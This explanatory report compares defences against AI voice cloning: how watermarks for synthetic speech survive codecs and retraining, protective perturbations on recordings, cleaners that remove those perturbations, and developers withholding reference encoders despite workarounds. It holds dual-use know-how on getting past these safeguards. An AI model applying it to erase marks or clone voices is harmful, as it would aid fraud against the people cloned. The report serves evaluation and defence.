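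The last five rows are neural codecs. A result near 1% means the detector did no better than chance. A neural codec's codes have to capture the words and the voice, but have little room for a faint mark. AudioSeal's detection rate after EnCodec also depended on the bitrate, falling from 99.2% at 12 kbps (thousand bits per second) to 62.7% at 6 kbps.

A mark can therefore disappear without anyone trying to remove it. Chernin and Fetaya (2026), in *CRAW*, note that calls, video meetings and online platforms routinely process speech with codecs and noise-removal software. But both older marks survived Opus, a conventional codec common in internet calls, in all of Juvela's recordings.

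Published results for the same method can differ widely. *DuraMark* (Mou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that AudioSeal's detection rate was 77.3% after the audio passed through EnCodec at 6 kbps, but a rough calculation from Chernin and Fetaya's figures gives about 8%. One likely reason is that Chernin and Fetaya judged every method by how many message bits it recovered. But AudioSeal's main purpose is to recognise whether a mark is present and where (Hu, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating Codec-Internal Latent Audio Watermarking for Neural Codec Robustness*).

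### Marks designed to survive codecs

One solution is to pass speech through a codec during training, but the choice of codec makes a large difference. When Juvela trained a watermark with EnCodec alone, the detector recognised it in 99.7% of recordings after EnCodec and in 1.1% after Mimi. Training with both Mimi and another codec, SNAC, gave the much broader protection shown in the table above. Listeners noticed no clear loss of quality. Detection still fell to 51% after the speech passed through two random codecs in succession, and to 22% after three.

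CRAW adds a 10-bit message to finished speech. Its developers trained it with noise, filters and a codec called FACodec, which made the mark robust but more audible. The speech's score on PESQ, an automatic measure of speech quality, fell from 4.02 to 3.06. Chernin and Fetaya consider speech that scores above 4 almost free of audible differences.

They recovered nearly all of that quality in two ways. First, they let the detector concentrate on the most useful moments of a recording, so the mark no longer had to be equally strong throughout. Second, they removed the mark from the tenth of the spectrogram where it harmed quality most. To make up for the lost parts, CRAW stores each bit three times and takes a majority vote. If each copy has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that the vote is wrong is

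3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

Chernin and Fetaya report F1 scores, which combine missed marks and false alarms. With 1% false alarms, a detector that missed nothing would score about 0.995. CRAW scored 0.987 after EnCodec, 0.974 after FACodec and 0.826 after TiCodec, while none of the five older methods exceeded 0.252 on any of these codecs. If the test contained equal numbers of marked and unmarked recordings, CRAW's detector caught about 71% of the marked ones after TiCodec. CRAW's final score on PESQ, a measure of speech quality, was 3.99, compared with 4.25 for AudioSeal. CRAW takes about 0.17 seconds per clip on a graphics processor, which could be a nuisance in live conversation.

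DuraMark stores its message in the rhythm of the speech. It measures each syllable in frames, which are short, equal slices of time. An even number of frames stands for 0 and an odd number for 1. If a syllable's frame count doesn't match the digit to be stored, the program makes the syllable one frame longer or shorter, choosing the length to which the speech model assigns the higher probability.

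For example, suppose the model plans four syllables of 9, 12, 8 and 11 frames, and the message is 1, 1, 0, 1. Only the second syllable has to change, to 11 or 13 frames. To check a recording, the detector estimates the length d of each syllable and calculates

score = average of −cos(πd) × w

where w is 1 if the syllable should be odd and −1 if it should be even. A perfect match scores 1, and unmarked speech should score close to 0. If the detector estimates the four syllables at 9.1, 12.8, 8.0 and 11.5 frames, the terms are 0.95, 0.81, 1 and 0, and the score is 0.69. The last syllable contributes nothing because its estimated length is halfway between odd and even.

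A codec has to preserve the rhythm of speech to sound natural, so this mark survives well. Mou and colleagues tested DuraMark on Mandarin speech at a false-positive rate of 1%. Under every type of processing they tried, the detector recognised at least 97.3% of marked recordings when it had the exact text, and at least 96.1% when it had to rely on speech recognition for the text. After processing with the codec SpeechTokenizer, DuraMark reached 98.4% with the exact text, compared with 0.4% for AudioSeal. Short recordings were somewhat harder, and the detector recognised 94.2% of marked speech with 17 to 32 syllables when it didn't have the exact text.

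Any loss of quality was too small to measure reliably. Eleven native speakers rated the watermarked speech 4.04 out of 5 for naturalness and the unmarked speech 4.05. But Mou and colleagues did not test changes in playback speed, which alter the syllable lengths that carry the message. They also tested only Mandarin, in which each written character is one syllable. Other languages may be harder to divide into syllables.

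*NeuMark-Native* (Wu, Huang and Toda, 2026) places a 16-bit message in the codes that a speech model generates. It spreads the message across all the layers of code for each moment of speech, so some of it is likely to survive if a codec discards fine detail. The tests used a strict false-positive limit of 0.1%. The table gives averages over 12 ordinary conditions, including one with no processing, and nine neural-codec settings. The second set of voices and texts came from a collection not used in training.

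| Detection rate | Ordinary conditions | Neural codecs | Neural codecs, second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| WavMark | 93.1% | 9.5% | 9.2% |
| AudioSeal | 92.0% | 44.5% | 42.2% |
| NeuMark-Native | 96.1% | 60.5% | 49.0% |

NeuMark-Native did better than AudioSeal after the audio passed through codecs, but on the second set it still missed half the marked recordings. The mark had little effect on quality, lowering an automatic naturalness score from 3.66 to 3.63. However, the speech was poor even without the mark, with a speech recogniser getting about 36% of the words wrong, so the experiment doesn't show how the method would affect the much clearer speech of current models.

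Making a watermark more robust often reduces audio quality. Hu and colleagues trained theirs more heavily on the EnCodec codec, which raised the share of a 32-bit message that survived the codec from 78.8% to 97.1% but lowered the PESQ speech-quality score from 3.73 to 3.43.

Some codecs make the watermarks from nearly every method undetectable. In *NeuMark* (Wu, Huang and Toda, 2026), an earlier study of marks in codec codes, detection accuracy after speech passed through WavTokenizer was between 49% and 51% for six of the seven systems, which is no better than guessing. The seventh reached 62%. WavTokenizer compresses speech so heavily that it leaves little room for a mark.

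Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Watermark Speech Synthesis Against Model-Driven Reconstruction*, inserted test patterns into speech and passed the speech through codecs, vocoders and noise-removal programs. No type of pattern survived all of this processing. Their system, THRIVE, therefore adds the watermark message at several stages of generation and uses two detectors, one for the waveform and one for the spectrogram. It recovered 87.6% of the message bits on average. THRIVE is designed for a hosted service whose internal workings are hidden from attackers, so this result doesn't apply to a model that people run themselves.

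Watermarks are also vulnerable to deliberate removal. In September 2026, Ding, Ma and colleagues reported in *SweepMark* an attack that succeeded in 92% of cases on one set of recordings and 96% on another, averaged over four watermarking methods.

### Can a mark in the weights survive retraining?

P2Mark adds its message to the component that produces the waveform, which can be either a vocoder or a codec's decoder. Ren and colleagues first train a small correction to the component's weights, then combine the two:

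W = W₀ + B·S·A

Here W₀ is the original weights, A and B are small tables of numbers learned in training, and S depends on the message. The developer publishes only the resulting weights, W, with no separate watermark file. The developer can give each release a different message by changing S, without retraining.

The detector recovered all 16 bits from undamaged speech. Speech quality, measured by PESQ, fell only slightly, from 3.25 to 3.21 for the vocoder and from 3.52 to 3.48 for the codec. A 32-bit message lowered the scores further, to 3.04 and 3.42. Other ways of changing the weights have reduced quality more. In the *VocBulwark* experiments, an older method called HiFi-GANw lowered a vocoder's PESQ score from 3.66 to 2.59.

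Simple changes to the code cannot remove a watermark that is part of the weights, but Ren and colleagues' broader claim that users cannot remove it is too strong. The waveform component is often a separate file, and a user who has a compatible unmarked version could use that instead. Juvela deliberately kept the marked decoder compatible with existing codes, which makes it easy to add to current speech models but also means the unmarked decoder would still work. A developer who relies on this kind of mark therefore has to keep unmarked versions private from the start.

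A user could also retrain the marked component. Neither Ren and colleagues nor Juvela report testing this. Ren and colleagues leave attacks by people with access to the weights to future work, and they also didn't test P2Mark against neural codecs. The closest evidence on retraining comes from text models, where a mark in the weights makes the model slightly more likely to produce certain word patterns.

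*WoE Wrote It?* (2026) describes such a mark for two open text models and reports that, after 1,000 steps of further training on ordinary web text, the detector still recognised 60% to 66% of marked texts, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Detection fell to between 17% and 39% for two older methods. In *OpenMarkX* (2025), the detection rate for the best mark was 70% after 300 steps and 37% after 1,500, even though the test allowed a higher false-positive rate of 5%. The retraining in these tests required no knowledge of how the mark worked.

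Other tests show the same decline at different speeds. In *OpenStamp* (2026), all four watermarks tested in Llama 2, an open text model from Meta, weakened over 2,500 steps. One mark in *MarkTune* (2025) was still fairly easy to detect after 1,500 steps, while two older ones were not.

A weakened watermark can still help a developer prove that a company is using their model, because the developer can test several outputs. If the detector recognises 60% of outputs and each test is independent, it has a 99% chance of recognising at least one of five outputs. The chance of at least one false alarm also rises, from 1% to about 5%. Someone judging a suspicious phone call has only one recording to test, so they don't get this benefit.

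A watermark may survive fine-tuning more easily in a speech model than in a text model. A user who fine-tunes a speech model on a new voice might retrain only the network that predicts the codes, which would leave the marked decoder, and so the watermark, unchanged. A user who wanted to remove the watermark could still retrain the decoder, but it is unclear how much training that would take or how much the speech would suffer.

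### Which open models mark their speech?

Chatterbox, a family of open voice-cloning models from Resemble AI, adds a watermark called PerTh by default. It does so in all 25 languages and in copies that people run on their own computers (Jin, 2026, *Chatterbox Multilingual v3*). To human ears, a loud tone hides quieter tones close to it in frequency, so PerTh places its signal within a few hertz of the peaks in a person's speech, according to Resemble AI.

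The program adds the PerTh watermark in a final step after the model generates the speech. The watermark is therefore "on by default" only for people who use the published program unchanged, and anyone who changes the program can leave it out. Some business users are also an exception, because developers who run the version packaged by the chipmaker NVIDIA must ask Resemble AI for access to the watermarking tool.

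Resemble AI also publishes the detector. Sample code in *Chatterbox Turbo* (2025) returns 1.0 for marked audio and 0.0 for unmarked audio. The detector lets a journalist or a platform check a recording without asking the company, but it also lets someone who has tampered with a recording check whether the mark is gone.

The company's accuracy figures are hard to interpret because they may describe different conditions and none comes with a false-positive rate. Resemble AI's *Resemble Text-to-Speech* gives about 95% detection accuracy, while its *Models overview* gives 99.9% decoding accuracy. Jin puts detection at nearly 100% for unmodified audio and says it declines gradually as people edit the recording. Jin also acknowledges that the company had not published systematic tests of deliberate attempts to remove the mark.

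Resemble AI had stopped selling speech generation by August 2026 and now develops detection tools. The Chatterbox code and models remain available, but without support or updates. If somebody finds a reliable way to remove the PerTh watermark, users can't count on the company to release a stronger version.

Someone who wants speech without a watermark may not need to modify Chatterbox, because they can use another model, such as ZONOS3-Mini, whose technical report doesn't mention one.

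### What a detector's answer means

If a reliable detector finds a mark, the recording has probably passed through a particular watermarking program. A mark that carries a longer message may also identify the model or the customer account. PerTh gives only a yes-or-no answer, so it can't show which version of Chatterbox was used or who used it.

A mark also doesn't prove that the speech is synthetic. PerTh is open source, and anyone could use it to mark a genuine recording, perhaps to make a real statement look fake. A court or newsroom would need further evidence. The mark doesn't show that anyone meant to deceive either, since audiobooks and voice assistants carry the same mark as fraudulent calls.

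A missing watermark is weak evidence that speech is genuine. The speech may instead come from a model that doesn't add watermarks, the user may have left the mark out, or a codec may have erased it. Laws that require developers to mark synthetic audio can make watermarks more common, but they don't rule out these explanations.

Suppose a platform checks 10,000 recordings, of which 1,000 are synthetic. Only 300 of the synthetic ones were watermarked when they were generated. The detector recognises 60% of the watermarked recordings, close to NeuMark-Native's better result after neural codecs, and wrongly flags 0.1% of genuine recordings.

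| Detector's answer | Synthetic | Genuine | Share that is synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark found | 180 | 9 | 95% |
| No mark found | 820 | 8,991 | 8% |

Finding a watermark raises the chance that a recording is synthetic from 10% to 95%, while finding none lowers it only to about 8%.

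## Can people protect their recordings from being cloned?

Speakers can make a recording harder to clone by altering it slightly before they publish it. Unlike detectors and watermarks, which deal with synthetic speech after it is made, this protective perturbation is meant to make a model that learns from the recording or copies it produce the wrong voice or unclear speech. The best systems spoil most clones when the cloner uses the altered file as it is. Cleaning the file first largely defeats older systems and weakens newer ones, and no system protects unaltered recordings that are already public.

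### Misleading the encoder or leaving nothing to learn

Zero-shot cloning depends on the reference encoder, so protection against it has to move the recording's embedding away from the speaker's. The method resembles the attack on reference recordings described earlier, but here the speaker uses it in self-defence. In its simplest form, the program looks for the change δ that minimises

cos(E(x), E(x + δ)), with every sample of δ between −ε and ε

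where x is the recording and E is the encoder. AntiFake, a 2023 system that researchers often use for comparison, instead moves the embedding towards a chosen person with a very different voice.

Fine-tuning is harder to prevent, because the model passes over the recordings many times and adjusts its weights to them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSpeech*, take an approach that sounds backwards: they make the recordings *easier* for the model to fit. Training changes a model's weights in order to reduce its errors. If the altered recording already produces small errors, training has little to correct, and the model learns little about the voice. SafeSpeech also pushes the model's output towards random noise. It minimises

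L = D₁(output, protected recording) + β · D₂(output, noise) + α · P

where D₁ and D₂ measure differences between spectrograms, P measures the loss of audible quality, β is 10 and α is 0.05.

*E2E-VGuard* describes a later system, from some of the same researchers, that covers both kinds of cloning. It misleads several encoders at once, as well as the speech recogniser that people usually use to transcribe recordings for fine-tuning. The recogniser writes down different words, so the model learns to match sounds with the wrong text.

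Both systems set ε at 8/255, or about 3% of the largest value a sample can take. A change of that size is small relative to loud speech, but in a quiet passage that peaks at a tenth of the maximum, it can reach almost a third of the speech's peak amplitude. Each system therefore also penalizes audible changes. E2E-VGuard's penalty uses a model of hearing to hide the change beneath louder sounds of similar frequency.

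### How well the systems work on untouched files

The developers of both systems used an ECAPA-TDNN encoder to measure how similar each clone was to the real speaker, and counted a score above 0.25 as a successful copy of the voice. They also measured the word error rate, the share of words that a speech recogniser gets wrong in the clone. This rate can exceed 100% because the recogniser may add words that nobody said. If it mishears four words of a ten-word sentence, misses three and adds five, the rate is 120%.

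The table shows some of the results. "Unseen" means that the developers did not use the model to design the protection.

| System and cloning model | Similarity, unprotected → protected | Word error rate, unprotected → protected |
|---|---|---|
| SafeSpeech, BERT-VITS2, fine-tuned | 0.60 → 0.20 | 24% → 100% |
| SafeSpeech, VITS, fine-tuned, unseen | 0.65 → 0.18 | 20% → 93% |
| SafeSpeech, StyleTTS 2, fine-tuned, unseen | 0.59 → −0.01 | 24% → 58% |
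| E2E-VGuard, GPT-SoVITS, fine-tuned | 0.69 → 0.12 | 3% → 66% |
| E2E-VGuard, Llasa-8B, fine-tuned, unseen | 0.64 → 0.13 | 7% → 80% |
| E2E-VGuard, F5-TTS, zero-shot, unseen | 0.68 → 0.05 | 4% → 11% |
| E2E-VGuard, XTTS-v2, zero-shot, unseen | 0.56 → 0.17 | 1% → 6% |

Zhang and colleagues designed SafeSpeech's changes to recordings using only BERT-VITS2, then tested them on nine other models, four with fine-tuning and five with zero-shot cloning. The protection carried over well to most of them. The similarity of F5-TTS clones fell from 0.885 to 0.094, while that of clones from FishSpeech, the zero-shot model most resistant to the protection, was still 0.301. Protection against StyleTTS 2 was weaker on a second speech dataset, where the word error rate rose only from 7% to 17% and similarity was still 0.27.

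Newer models can also get past SafeSpeech. In *E2E-VGuard*'s tests, CosyVoice learned from SafeSpeech-protected recordings and produced clear speech, with 8.6% of words wrong and a similarity of 0.46. E2E-VGuard reduced the similarity to 0.09 on the same model, but its developers had used CosyVoice's encoder to design it.

E2E-VGuard's wider results don't depend on that advantage. Twelve of the 16 open models tested were not used in its design, and the version that does not aim at a particular substitute voice kept similarity below 0.23 on all 16. On three commercial services, from ByteDance, Alibaba and MiniMax, average similarity fell from 0.69 to 0.20.

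Many of the zero-shot clones were still easy to understand. IndexTTS, for example, got fewer than 5% of the words wrong but produced speech in a different voice. Zhang and colleagues argue that protection should also ruin the quality of the speech, because criminals could use a clear synthetic voice to hide their identity. But clear speech that doesn't sound like the person being cloned does that person little harm, and criminals can get clear synthetic voices anywhere.

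A third system, described by Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SpeechShield*, is meant to survive cleaning and to work fast enough for live speech. Vowels concentrate their energy at a basic frequency and its multiples, with gaps in between. SpeechShield disturbs this pattern by filling the gaps. It measures the result as

flatness = geometric mean / arithmetic mean

of the strengths at different frequencies. If two frequencies have strengths of 1 and 9, the geometric mean is 3, the arithmetic mean is 5 and the flatness is 0.6. If both have a strength of 5, the flatness is 1. A flatter spectrum reveals less about the voice. A program that removes noise also has more trouble separating the change from the speech, because both occupy the same frequencies.

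Liu and colleagues fine-tuned five models on protected English audiobooks. They had used only one of the five, BERT-VITS2, to design the changes.

| Average over five models | Similarity | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.44 | 32% |
| SafeSpeech, with its penalty for audible changes | 0.24 | 80% |
| SafeSpeech, without the penalty | 0.15 | 89% |
| SpeechShield | 0.09 | 97% |

SpeechShield failed against Seed-VC, which uses a single clip of someone's voice to make another person's speech sound like them. The clones scored 0.79 for similarity. Adding an encoder to SpeechShield's objective cut the score to 0.19, and E2E-VGuard would have a similar effect. So although the standard version of SpeechShield protects against fine-tuning, users shouldn't rely on it to prevent zero-shot cloning.

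### What the listener hears

None of these changes is inaudible. Zhang and colleagues asked 80 people to judge recordings protected with SafeSpeech. The listeners recognised the same speaker in 98% of answers but rated the naturalness at only 3.2 out of 5. In a survey of 36 people for *E2E-VGuard*, protected recordings scored 3.5 and the originals 4.8. *E2E-VGuard* states that it aims for usable recordings rather than ones that sound identical to the original.

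SpeechShield changes the recording far more than E2E-VGuard does. Its signal-to-noise ratio is about −2.5 decibels, so the change has nearly twice the power of the speech. E2E-VGuard's ratio is 18.5 decibels, so the speech has about 70 times the power of the change. These figures probably exaggerate the audible difference, because SpeechShield passes the recording through a compressor that can shift the sound waves without much effect on how they sound. Even so, SpeechShield's recordings scored 2.1 on an automatic measure of naturalness, compared with 3.2 for recordings with random noise. Liu and colleagues report no listening test.

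Stronger protection reduces quality more. When Liu and colleagues raised SpeechShield's limit on change from 0.1 to 0.6, similarity fell from 0.24 to 0.02 and naturalness from 2.5 to 1.7. Someone who posts a family video might accept that, but an audiobook narrator or podcaster probably would not, even though they have the most to lose because hours of their clean speech are online.

### Protecting live speech

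Most protection systems need the finished recording and a powerful graphics processor. E2E-VGuard takes about 100 seconds per clip. *FreeTalk* (2025) computes one reusable change to the audio for each speaker, which a program can repeat to fit a recording of any length. SpeechShield also prepares a starting point for each speaker, then adjusts it to each new clip in a few steps.

With this shortcut, SpeechShield took 1.9 seconds to process clips averaging 3.4 seconds. Liu and colleagues suggest using shorter pieces for a live stream. Protecting a 0.9-second piece took 0.65 seconds if the user accepted a word error rate of 75% in the clone. The program has to collect each piece before altering it, so the audience would hear the speaker at least a second and a half late. That delay hardly matters for a lecture but would be a nuisance in conversation. The tests ran on an Nvidia A800, a data-centre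 processor that few streamers own.

To simulate live use, Liu and colleagues played audiobook recordings through loudspeakers, re-recorded them with ordinary microphones and then protected the new recordings. Clones made by fine-tuning on the protected versions scored at most 0.08 for similarity.

Software on the speaker's computer can't stop a member of the audience from recording the talk on a phone. Zhang and colleagues tried to make such recordings unusable for cloning by playing SafeSpeech's noise aloud in the room, where everyone would hear it. A phone half a metre away recorded both the noise and the speaker. At 40 decibels, the noise prevented FishSpeech and XTTS from cloning the voice, and at 50 decibels it also prevented F5-TTS from doing so.

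### When the cloner cleans the file first

A cloner who gets a poor result may suspect that the recording is protected and try to remove the protection. In *De-AntiFake*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works against three older protection systems, none of which they had developed. They cloned 25 speakers from unprotected speech with six programs and kept 739 clones that passed at least one of two voice checks. They then remade these clones from protected recordings, with and without first trying to remove the protection.

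AudioPure, an existing cleaner, uses a diffusion model as described earlier. Fan and colleagues found that it removes the protection but blurs the voice, so they built PhonePuRe, which adds a second stage that uses the text of the speech to restore its details. The table shows the share of clones that passed. Cells with two figures give one for each of the two voice checks.

| Protection | Not cleaned | AudioPure | PhonePuRe |
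|---|---|---|---|
| AntiFake | 15% / 16% | 40% / 45% | 66% / 76% |
| AttackVC | 11% / 11% | 73% / 78% | 75% / 86% |
| VoiceGuard | 4% / 4% | 66% / 71% | 72% / 83% |

When protected recordings were cleaned with PhonePuRe, two-thirds or more of the clones made from them passed. Twenty listeners also found these clones more like the real speaker than clones of uncleaned recordings. Fan and colleagues warn that such protection may give people a "false sense of security". Yue and colleagues write that PhonePuRe largely neutralises this kind of protection.

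AntiFake was also less effective against programs it had not been designed to block, even when nobody had cleaned the recordings. Between 33% and 46% of the clones passed on OpenVoice and Seed-VC, compared with at most 6% on the four programs it was designed against.

Liu and colleagues later tested SafeSpeech, which Fan and colleagues had not. They cleaned protected recordings and then fine-tuned BERT-VITS2 on them. Each cell below shows the clone's word error rate and its similarity to the speaker. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues measured 24% and 0.60 for the same model trained on unprotected speech from the same collection.

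| Protection | Demucs v3 (noise removal) | AudioPure | PhonePuRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntiFake | 34%, 0.39 | 35%, 0.41 | 25%, 0.51 |
| SafeSpeech | 51%, 0.30 | 66%, 0.28 | 45%, 0.39 |
| SpeechShield | 93%, 0.13 | 88%, 0.18 | 71%, 0.27 |

PhonePuRe removed nearly all of AntiFake's effect and more than half of SafeSpeech's effect on clarity. SpeechShield held up best, but so far only its developers have reported such a test. Even in that test, PhonePuRe raised the similarity of the clones above the 0.25 that Zhang and colleagues count as success.

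That threshold is low, however. In the WeBank experiment described earlier, which used the same type of encoder, the clones that passed a strict voice check 43% of the time had an average similarity of 0.56. A clone that scores 0.27 and garbles most of its words would be unlikely to pass such a check or fool a relative.

### How the defenders reply

Developers of protection systems usually respond that they have tested their systems against cleaning. Zhang and colleagues report that after noise removal, clones made from recordings protected by SafeSpeech had a word error rate of 57% and a similarity of 0.28, and conclude that the protection holds. But by their own similarity threshold, the average clone had copied the voice. For recordings protected by E2E-VGuard, noise removal cut the word error rate of GPT-SoVITS clones from 66% to 23%, but similarity rose only to 0.24.

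In *RVCBench*, Jin, Liao and colleagues (2026) independently tested several protection systems on 18 open models and found that SafeSpeech disrupted cloning the most. Ordinary noise removal slightly improved some models' clones, but most remained clearly worse than those made from unprotected speech. The researchers call this noise removal "naive" and did not test a method built to remove the protection, such as PhonePuRe.

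Whether a recording stays protected depends heavily on the method used to clean it. *Silence-the-Mimic* (2026) presents a system that protects a recording in one to four seconds. After each of four cleaning operations, such as filtering and resampling, more than 91% of clones were still rejected. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, such simple operations also did little against AntiFake, but PhonePuRe defeated it. The E2E-VGuard tests likewise covered noise removal, filters and compression, but no diffusion-based cleaner.

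A protection system designed against a particular cleaner might do better. Fan and colleagues tested this by giving the protector full access to PhonePuRe, but more than 80% of the resulting clones still passed one of the voice checks. PhonePuRe adds random noise and works in many steps, so the protector can only estimate which changes will survive. The researchers tested only one older protection method and one cloning program, so a better design might still work.

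*SceneGuard* (2025) argues that inaudible changes to a recording are fragile by nature, and instead adds audible background noise that suits the scene. According to *Preemptive defense against re-identification attacks on voice anonymization via adversarial perturbation* (2026), cleaning a protected recording distorts the speech and takes computing power even when it works. This may discourage someone who wants to clone thousands of strangers, but it would hardly stop a criminal who is after one company director, especially as Fan and colleagues have published the code for their cleaner.

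### Robust models and protected speakers

Speakers can try to prevent cloning by altering their recordings so that a model speaks in the wrong voice, but attackers may alter recordings to get the same result. If a developer makes the model resist those attacks, it will also resist the speakers' alterations. Adversarial training of an encoder, for example, would remove much of the protection that depends on misleading the encoder.

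Developers have good reasons to want robust models. People clone voices from noisy phone recordings, and a patient who has lost the ability to speak may have no better recording to use. Jin and colleagues therefore treat protective changes to a recording as another disturbance that a good model should withstand, like traffic noise or other people's voices. They describe MOSS-TTSD and Spark-TTS, which protected recordings disrupted badly, as lacking resilience, although for the speaker this disruption means the protection worked. They recommend that developers train future models with such changes in mind, though they also want the results to make voice cloning safer.

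The conflict is less severe for fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues tested a cloner who uses adversarial training on recordings protected with SafeSpeech. When the training used changes as large as the protection's own, the word error rate fell only from 100% to 83%, and similarity stayed at about 0.2. When they halved the size of the protective change, the same kind of training lowered the rate to as little as 55%. Speakers who choose a less audible setting are therefore easier to clone in this way.

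A company that runs a cloning service could respect the speaker's wishes by rejecting recordings that appear protected instead of cleaning them, but someone who runs an open model at home can ignore those wishes and add any cleaning tool to the program.

### Recordings that are already public

Fan et al. and Zhang et al. both assume that the cloner has only protected recordings, which is unrealistic for most people. Old videos, podcasts and voice messages remain available, and friends, employers and journalists publish recordings that the speaker never had a chance to protect. A fraudster can also phone the victim and record the call.

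Zero-shot cloning needs only one unprotected clip, so a person who protects 49 of their 50 online recordings can still be cloned from the fiftieth. Partial protection helps more against fine-tuning, which needs several minutes of usable speech, but it is unclear how much unprotected speech would undo the protection. Zhang et al. and Liu et al. both mixed protected recordings with clean ones and found that the protection largely held, but the clean recordings came from other people.

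Protection makes the most sense for someone with little speech online, such as a child whose parents are about to post a first video. But they have to choose a method without knowing which voice-cloning models and tools for removing protection will exist later. A recording protected with AntiFake in 2023 could be attacked with PhonePuRe two years later, and the speaker could not strengthen the copies others had already saved.

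## What have developers withheld, and did withholding work?

Developers who want to limit voice cloning usually publish the network that generates speech but withhold the reference encoder needed to copy a new voice. Kyutai instead put one model's cloning weights behind an access form, and Microsoft withdrew a model after people misused it. Copies of the gated and withdrawn files remain online. A missing encoder is a bigger obstacle, but users can sometimes work around it. In the main study of this problem, about half of the voices recovered without an encoder passed a moderately strict voice check, and about one in nine passed a stricter one.

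| Model | Published | Withheld | Stated reason | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MegaTTS 3 (ByteDance, 2025) | Weights, code, ready-made voice files | Reference encoder | "Security issues" | A substitute encoder appeared |
| Kyutai TTS 1.6B (July 2025) | Weights, code, a library of voices | Voice embedding model | Cloning only with consent | Kyutai released a different model that clones |
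| VibeVoice-TTS (Microsoft, August 2025) | Weights in two sizes, code | Code and larger weights, withdrawn in September | Misuse | Copies stayed online |
| VibeVoice-Realtime (Microsoft, December 2025) | Weights, code, preset voices | Encoder | Deepfake risk, and speed | Far more downloads than the older model |
| Pocket TTS (Kyutai, January 2026) | Code, and weights that can't clone | Cloning weights, behind an access gate | None, but the terms forbid cloning without consent | Ungated copies appeared |
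| Voxtral TTS (Mistral, March 2026) | Weights, 20 preset voices | Encoder | None | A workaround appeared |
| Supertonic 2 (Supertone, 2026) | Weights, 10 preset voices | Reference encoder | Not known | A researcher recovered voices without it |

The last column covers only what people can do with each model. It is unclear whether any of these restrictions reduced fraud, because the fraud records described earlier don't identify the programs criminals used.

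### Encoders that the developers never published

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, released MegaTTS 3 without the parameters of its encoder, which converts voice clips into files of numbers, "for security issues". Users can choose only from voices that ByteDance has already converted. Researchers who need another voice can submit clips of up to 24 seconds. If ByteDance finds no safety problem, it adds the converted voice to a public folder.

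This procedure screens the voice but not the people who will use it. Once the file is public, anyone can use the model to generate any speech in that voice. ByteDance doesn't explain what counts as a safety problem, so it is unclear whether the speaker must consent.

Some users objected to the missing encoder. In *Request for Full Release of MegaTTS3*, a user called twpc argued that outside developers could find and fix vulnerabilities if they had it. That is true of programming errors, but outside review would not stop people from using the encoder to copy a stranger's voice, because it is designed to copy voices. Somebody outside ByteDance later published a substitute encoder, though it is unclear how closely its clones match those of the original.

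The French laboratory Kyutai withheld the same kind of component, the voice embedding model, when it released TTS 1.6B on 3 July 2025. It gave a more specific reason: "to ensure people's voices are only cloned consensually". TTS 1.6B copies a person's voice, intonation and mannerisms from a ten-second sample. Users choose instead from a library of voices, which Kyutai built from research collections and recordings that volunteers donated anonymously.

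Kyutai withheld a strong voice-cloning capability. In its own tests on English news articles, the model's cloned voices scored 77.1 out of 100 for similarity to the original speaker, compared with 70.3 for the open model Chatterbox and 57.4 for the better of two ElevenLabs models.

Kyutai chose this restriction over a watermark because users of an open model can easily switch a watermark off. In its early experiments, passing speech through Mimi, Kyutai's own codec, also erased every watermark that existing speech models used. Juvela's newer watermark usually survives Mimi, but users could still switch it off.

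In 2026, Kyutai still let only its own developers use the program that computes new voice embeddings for TTS 1.6B. It is unclear whether anyone has found a way around this restriction. By then, however, people could clone voices with another Kyutai model, Pocket TTS.

### An encoder missing without explanation

Mistral released Voxtral TTS in March 2026. VentureBeat's *Mistral AI just released a text-to-speech model it says beats ElevenLabs* (2026) described the release as "the full model weights", but the public files don't contain the encoder's weights. Without them, any attempt to clone a voice from a recording produces an error, according to vLLM's *mistralai/Voxtral-4B-TTS-2603*, a guide to running the model with the vLLM program.

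Mistral AI's *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603* gives no reason for leaving out the encoder. It offers 20 preset voices and refers users who want a different voice to AI Studio, the company's online service. The decision may have been commercial. Slator's *Mistral Completes Voxtral Speech Stack With Launch of Text-to-Speech Model* reports that businesses have to use Mistral's paid service, at $0.016 per 1,000 characters. It also reports that listeners preferred Voxtral's clones to those of ElevenLabs Flash v2.5 in 68.4% of Mistral's comparisons. The public weights don't include the cloning feature used in those comparisons.

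Safety could also have been a reason, since a company that clones voices on its own servers can check recordings and close accounts. Without a statement from Mistral, though, the missing encoder is not evidence of a safety policy. daily.dev, a site for programmers, has since summarised a public workaround that doesn't need the encoder.

### How good is a voice recovered without the encoder?

In *Extracting Voice Styles from Frozen TTS Models via Gradient-Based Inverse Optimization* (July 2026), Gyeongmin Kim of Hanyang University in Seoul studied Supertonic 2, a small open model that comes with ten preset voices and no encoder. The model represents each voice as a set of numbers. Kim adjusted these numbers, without changing the model, until its speech resembled a recording of the target speaker.

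The targets were 147 speakers, 103 from studio recordings and 44 from recordings by volunteers. Kim used one recording of each speaker, 3 to 16 seconds long, and didn't need a transcript. Recovering a voice took about 90 seconds on a graphics processor. The model then read 100 new sentences in each recovered voice and in the preset voice the search had started from.

Kim scored the results with an ECAPA-TDNN verifier. The recovered voices had an average similarity of 0.419 to their targets, compared with 0.129 for the presets. Recordings of two different people averaged 0.100, so the presets were hardly closer to the target than a stranger would be. A second real recording of the same studio speaker typically scored 0.680, so the recovered voices covered a little more than half the distance between a preset and the real person. Each of the 147 recovered voices was closer to its target than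 the preset was.

The table shows how many of these voices the verifier would accept at three thresholds.

| Threshold | Recovered voices accepted | Preset voices accepted | Real recordings of the target accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of strangers accepted | 89.1% | 2.7% | 100% |
| Equal error rate (EER), 1.0% | 51.7% | 1.4% | 99.0% |
| 0.1% of strangers accepted | 11.6% | 0% | 95.1% |

Kim concludes that withholding the encoder "removed a convenience but not the capability", which fairly describes the results at the two looser thresholds. At the strictest threshold, however, 130 of the 147 recovered voices failed, so withholding the encoder did more than inconvenience an attacker trying to get into a particular person's account.

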